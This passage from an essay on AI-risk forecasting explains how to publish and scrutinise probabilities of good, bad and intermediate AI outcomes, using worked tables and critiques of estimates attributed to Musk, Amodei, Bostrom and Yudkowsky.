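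Karnofsky insists that this isn't a reason to relax. He thinks the outcome could go many different ways, which is when extra effort matters most. This matches Moorhouse and Attubato's model, in which the same change in log odds adds few percentage points when success is very unlikely or nearly certain. Doubling the odds gives these results:

| Chance of success before | Chance after doubling the odds | Gain |
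|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.0002% | 0.0001 points |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 points |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 points |
| 95% | 97.4% | 2.4 points |

Someone who moves from Yudkowsky's view to Karnofsky's becomes more hopeful and has a stronger reason to work, assuming the same effort still doubles the odds. Moving from 50% to 95% also makes a person more hopeful, but leaves less to gain from working. So a higher probability of a good outcome should encourage a purely calculating reader only up to a point, and beyond that it becomes a reason to work on something else.

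People differ more than this calculation implies. Ladish says thinking about a glorious future helps him get up each morning. Yudkowsky says he worked hardest when survival seemed closer to 50%, burned himself out to some degree, and now lets himself try a little less hard. Karnofsky finds it nice not to think humanity is doomed, but says this isn't a very big deal for him and he would enjoy his work at least as much if he were a pessimist.

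## Publishing a good-outcome figure and checking one published by others

For other people to be able to use a good-outcome probability, the forecaster has to name the outcome and the threshold for reaching it, give a date, and state any assumptions, such as that someone builds advanced AI. The forecaster also has to give the probabilities of disaster and of middle outcomes, and explain how they got the numbers. Readers who see both the good figure and the bad one have less reason to guess at the forecaster's attitude from the wording.

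### From "25% doom" to a full statement

Suppose a forecaster has said only that her P(doom) is 25%. When a colleague asks what she means, she says she was thinking of human extinction or an AI takeover by 2100, and assuming that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people will exist by then. The only positive figure anyone can calculate from this is a 75% chance, on that assumption, of avoiding those two disasters until 2100.

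She wants to report the chance that, in 2200, at least 95% of people live free from poverty and war, under governments they can remove. A world under lasting AI control can't meet that standard, because its people can't remove their rulers. So she needs only the first term of the formula for P(good), the chance of avoiding disaster times the chance of a good outcome if humanity does avoid it. She still has to make three new estimates:

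| Quantity | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster by 2100 | 25% | Original statement |
| Disaster between 2100 and 2200, if none before | 4% | New estimate |
| Standard met in 2200, if no disaster | 30% | New estimate |
| Most people worse off than in 2026, if no disaster | 21% | New estimate |
| Disaster by 2200 | 28% | 25% + 0.75 × 4% |
| Good outcome | 22% | 0.72 × 30% |
| Most people worse off, without a disaster | 15% | 0.72 × 21% |
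| Most people at least as well off, but standard not met | 35% | The remainder |

She isn't sure of any of these. If she could defend a disaster risk by 2200 of anywhere from 18% to 40%, and a chance of meeting the standard afterwards of anywhere from 15% to 50%, the chance of a good outcome could be as low as 9% (0.60 × 0.15) or as high as 41% (0.82 × 0.50). She therefore rounds her figures and publishes this:

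> If machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people exist by 2100, there is about a 20% chance that in 2200 at least 95% of people live free from poverty and war, under governments they can remove. There is about a 30% chance that humanity has died out or lost control to AI by then. The other 50% covers everything in between, including a 15% chance that most people live worse than in 2026. The forecast takes into account the safety work its author expects companies and governments to do. The numbers are her own judgement as of October 2026, and she could defend anything from 10% to 40% for the good outcome.

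A headline could shorten this to "20% good, 30% disaster, 50% in between, if advanced AI arrives". To drop the "if", she would need to estimate the chance that such machines will exist by 2100 and make a second set of estimates for a world without them.

### Musk's 80% and 90%

Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, has estimated the chance of a good AI outcome as well as a bad one. On the *All-In* podcast in September 2024, he predicted an 80% chance of prosperity and a 20% risk of "human annihilation", according to Business Insider's *Elon Musk explains his 80/20 prediction for what AI means for humans* (2024). The following month he put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10 to 20%, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance* (2024). His latest figures, from an interview with China Media Group, are about 90% for a favourable outcome and 10% for a negative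 one, as Life.ru reported on 26 September in *Личный R2-D2 вместо восстания машин* (2026).

Musk's figures for the chance of a good outcome, 80% and later 90%, don't establish that his estimate rose. The corresponding 10% chance of a bad outcome was already within the range he gave in October 2024, and his description of the bad outcome has changed from annihilation to a "negative" outcome. Annihilation is one kind of negative outcome, so a negative outcome should be at least as likely. Either he became considerably more hopeful or he was speaking loosely at least once.

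Both pairs of numbers add up to 100%, so they leave no probability for outcomes in between. For example, a future in which AI makes a few people immensely rich and most people slightly poorer is neither prosperity nor annihilation.

Musk's idea of a good outcome also differs from most. In July 2026 he told The Economist that humans would no longer be in charge in ten years, but that the likelier outcome was still "incredible abundance for all", according to International Business Times' *'Humans Won't Be in Charge in 10 Years'*. His good future seems to include humans losing control. Some of the AI safety leaders who answered the Summit on Existential Security's question about "permanent human disempowerment" might count that as a catastrophe, so his 80% and their 25% could partly cover the same futures.

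The prediction of abundance also had a condition, which is lost when someone quotes only the percentages. In *马斯克最新访谈*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn about the same interview, 赵 reports that Musk expected an age of plenty by about 2036, barring events such as a global nuclear war.

Musk has a financial interest in the good outcome, since he was raising billions of dollars for xAI when he gave the 10 to 20% figure. The estimate could still be right, and he was warning about AI in 2014, long before he founded the company. But people who invest in AI are paying for the abundance, so the probability of a good outcome deserves at least as much scrutiny as the probability of a bad one. He also uses the odds to explain why he takes part. When the interviewer asked whether he would board a rocket with a 10 to 20% chance of exploding, he said yes, and added that he couldn't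 stop AI even if he wanted to. But most of the people AI could kill haven't agreed to the risk, as a rocket passenger has.

### Amodei's 75%

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed in 2023 that things would go "really well", with a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%" that they would go wrong, according to Fortune (2023). By September 2025 he put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25% and the chance that they go "really, really well" at 75%. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that he was answering a question about his P(doom), a term he said he hated.

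Windows Central took the 25% to mean that Amodei sees a 75% chance that AI won't doom everyone. Amodei's own 75% is for things going "really, really well", which is a much stronger claim because it leaves no probability for a merely acceptable future. Neyman also gives 25% to his bad outcome, AI takeover, but only 15% to an extremely good future. We can't tell from the numbers whether the two men disagree greatly about the future or whether Amodei's "really, really well" is much easier to achieve than Neyman's "extremely well".

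Amodei's essays give some idea of what he means by a good outcome. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his earlier essay described a civilisation that had dealt with the risks and used AI to improve everyone's life, with advances in biology, economic development and peace. That sounds closer to Moorhouse and MacAskill's common-sense utopia than to a eutopia, so readers shouldn't take his 75% as the chance of a near-best future.

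In September 2026, Anthropic's CEO told CNN that he used to state unconditional probabilities because they were easy to express. NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?* reports that he now prefers to talk about paths. He said the chance of something going wrong is very low on the right path but could be higher than the 10% people quote on the wrong one. He thought a single figure sounds like "a roll of the dice". PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) reports that he believed the industry could greatly reduce the risk if it slowed down enough to gain a year or two and used the time to advance alignment.

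This is an improvement, because a forecast that depends on human choices should say which ones. But Amodei gave no number for either path. Suppose the two paths are equally likely. If the risk is 5% on the right path and 45% on the wrong one, the overall risk is 25%, and ensuring the right path would cut it by 20 percentage points. If the risks are 20% and 30%, the overall risk is still 25%, but ensuring the right path would cut it by only 5 points. Readers need the conditional figures to know how much a slowdown would reduce the risk, and the overall figure to know how worried Amodei is. An overall probability is useful even when people can affect the outcome. For example, citizens want to know how likely their country is to win a war, even though its choices affect the result.

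Amodei's interests are mixed. Anthropic sells AI, and he told CNN that going too slowly would leave the wrong people in charge of the technology, which is also a reason for Anthropic to keep building it. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that investors are pressing the leading companies to build quickly. But Amodei was publicly calling for a slower pace. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, claimed that many executives and senior researchers soften their wording for the press and express more fear in private. If Coxon is right, the figures that company leaders give publicly could be too hopeful, but this is one person's account.

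Another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, gave a figure that is easier to interpret. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* describes the event plainly, and International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI* adds that the estimate covers the next ten years.

### Bostrom's case for accepting the risk

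Musk's answer about the rocket is an informal version of an argument that Bostrom worked out in a 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence. A sufficiently good outcome can make even a very dangerous gamble look worthwhile. Bostrom's models are person-affecting, which means that they count only what happens to people who already exist. All of these people will die eventually without superintelligence, and they have about 40 years left on average. Suppose that superintelligence would either kill everyone, with probability p, or raise their life expectancy to 1,400 years. Launching it then increases life expectancy whenever

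(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any p below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the size of the benefit. If superintelligence would raise life expectancy only to 80 years, the limit would be 50%.

The simplest model compares launching now with never launching. Others allow for waiting while safety research reduces the danger. Suppose p starts at 50% and falls by 5% of its current value each year, while 2.5% of the people now alive die each year. Waiting for the first year raises the chance of surviving the launch from 50% to 52.5%, a relative gain of 5%, which outweighs the loss of the 2.5% who die before they can benefit. Once p has fallen to 32%, another year raises the chance of survival only from 68% to 69.6%, a relative gain of about 2.4%, which no longer outweighs that loss. The best time to launch is therefore after about nine years, with a 32% chance of killing everyone.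 Waiting another 40 years would reduce that chance to about 4%, but most people now alive would be dead by then.

A reader who reproduced this model objected to the whole approach. Bostrom had noted that p could also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies at the launch, so the reader compared two deals. In the first, there is a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone gets a very long life. In the second, 97% of people certainly die and the remaining 3% get the long lives. Under the simplest model, the two are equally good. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer the second, because the survivors could have children and rebuild. Yet nearly everyone would find the second deal horrible, so the reader concluded that the first must be at least as bad.

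Bostrom replied that the model shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, not when the risk is acceptable. His more complicated models allow for factors such as the diminishing value of extra years, but he said that even those models don't support any particular policy by themselves. He also thought that killing a random part of humanity might be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the numbers were the same. Some people also care about unequal results as well as unequal chances, which counts against the deal that saves only 3%.

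These are fair replies to the charge that Bostrom recommends a 97% risk, but they don't address future generations, whom the analysis excludes by assumption. Bostrom's own Maxipok rule would favour waiting for as long as doing so kept reducing existential risk. A reader who sees "a 68% chance of living for centuries" in an argument for building AI should therefore check whether it includes people not yet born. The simple models also omit middle outcomes, such as superintelligence leaving everyone alive but no healthier. If that were possible, accepting the same 32% risk of extinction would bring a much smaller expected benefit.

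### Yudkowsky's objections to any such number

Yudkowsky would prefer people to stop exchanging these numbers. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, a LessWrong post, reproduces his complaints. He thinks people should instead estimate the chance of doom given a particular course of action. He also objects that people with the same number may have completely different ideas of how AI will develop, and that forcing rough intuitions into figures may distort how a person thinks. Most people, he adds, have never practised making calibrated forecasts, in which the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. At parties, he says, people treat the number like an astrological sign, as a badge of identity, which makes it harder to think calmly about the facts.

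The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda declines to give a figure because he isn't confident in his answer and thinks the habit of asking for quick numbers makes them seem more important than they are.

Yudkowsky suggests asking a different question: "What is the minimum necessary and sufficient policy that you think would prevent extinction?" One reader answered that if AGI needs far larger models than today's, the minimum would be a permanent global halt, enforced by a military treaty between China and the United States. The reader added that perhaps no policy would be enough if a training run costing less than $50 million could produce AGI. A probability of doom would not have shown that the reader thought a halt might be necessary, or that the answer depended on the cost of training AGI.

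But other readers found the question confusing. It doesn't specify whether one government, many governments or the companies would adopt the policy, and several measures might be sufficient together when none is sufficient alone. The answer also depends on the same unstated assumptions about AI that make doom figures hard to interpret. One critic compared it to asking in 1920 for the minimum policy that would prevent Germany from invading France in the next 50 years, when no policy could have guaranteed that.

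The question also needs a probability, because someone has to decide how low the risk must be before a policy counts as preventing extinction. One reader guessed that the risk should be no higher than the background risk of nuclear war. Another remembered Yudkowsky saying he would accept any solution that got the risk of doom down to 50%. Those standards would lead to very different policies.

One defender of numbers thought "What's your P(AI takeover)?" was a reasonable question, and that it would be crazy to discuss takeover risk without ever giving an overall estimate. They constantly use such probabilities to choose between projects, for example by asking how likely takeover is if a responsible company has a three-year lead. Their main complaint about P(doom) was that it mixes AI takeover, human extinction and the loss of all future value, whose chances probably differ a lot. Another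 commenter described people who give a P(doom) of about 45% when they put extinction at 20% and takeover at 50%. A listener who assumed that doom meant extinction would think the speaker's estimate of extinction was more than double what it is.

These replies seem to answer most of Yudkowsky's case against a takeover figure, as long as the speaker names the event and gives at least one conditional estimate. A commenter in an older LessWrong discussion did this simply, putting the chance that any human is alive in 100 years at 7%, or 98% if all AI research magically stopped. The second number shows that the commenter's pessimism is almost entirely about AI.

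Nearly all the criticisms of a probability of doom also apply to a good-outcome figure, some more strongly. A good-outcome figure depends on what people do to avoid disaster and what they do afterwards, so it needs more conditions. It also combines at least two estimates, which makes it harder to infer a person's views from it. The risk of mixing different events is greater because "good" has more meanings than "extinction". Practice at forecasting would help only partly, because part of the judgement is moral.

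The complaint about identity is harder to assess. Few people currently identify themselves by their probability of a good outcome, but they might start to if optimists adopted that figure and pessimists kept P(doom). Reporting both figures together, along with those for the middle outcomes, would make this less likely, because no single number would show which side a person was on.

### Common failures

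Four mistakes account for most of the trouble with published figures:

| Failure | How it shows | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted threshold | The number stays in use while the description of "good" or "bad" changes | What is the probability for each description? |
| Unstated condition | The number changes a lot when someone mentions another policy or a world without advanced AI | What would the number be if that assumption were false? |
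| Subtraction from one | The good and bad figures add up to 100%, with nothing in between | How likely is a good outcome if the disaster doesn't happen? |
| False precision | The number has more digits than its author could defend | What range would you accept? |

A shifted threshold can be hard to notice because each statement may be true. For example, a speaker might give 80% as the chance of avoiding extinction, later call it the chance that AI "goes well", and return to the first meaning when a critic objects. Asking for both probabilities at once prevents this.

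Someone who accepts Dichotomy may give figures that add up to 100% without making a mistake. But that person should be able to explain why middle outcomes are so unlikely, and should give the same figure when estimating the probability of a good outcome directly.

False precision can occur at either end of the scale. According to Axios, the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of doom at 99.99%. Lowering that to 99.9% would look like a tiny correction but make a future without doom ten times as likely. Hinton told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess". A range expresses a guess better than words such as "probably", which people interpret differently, but it should be wide enough to include the values the forecaster might give next month.
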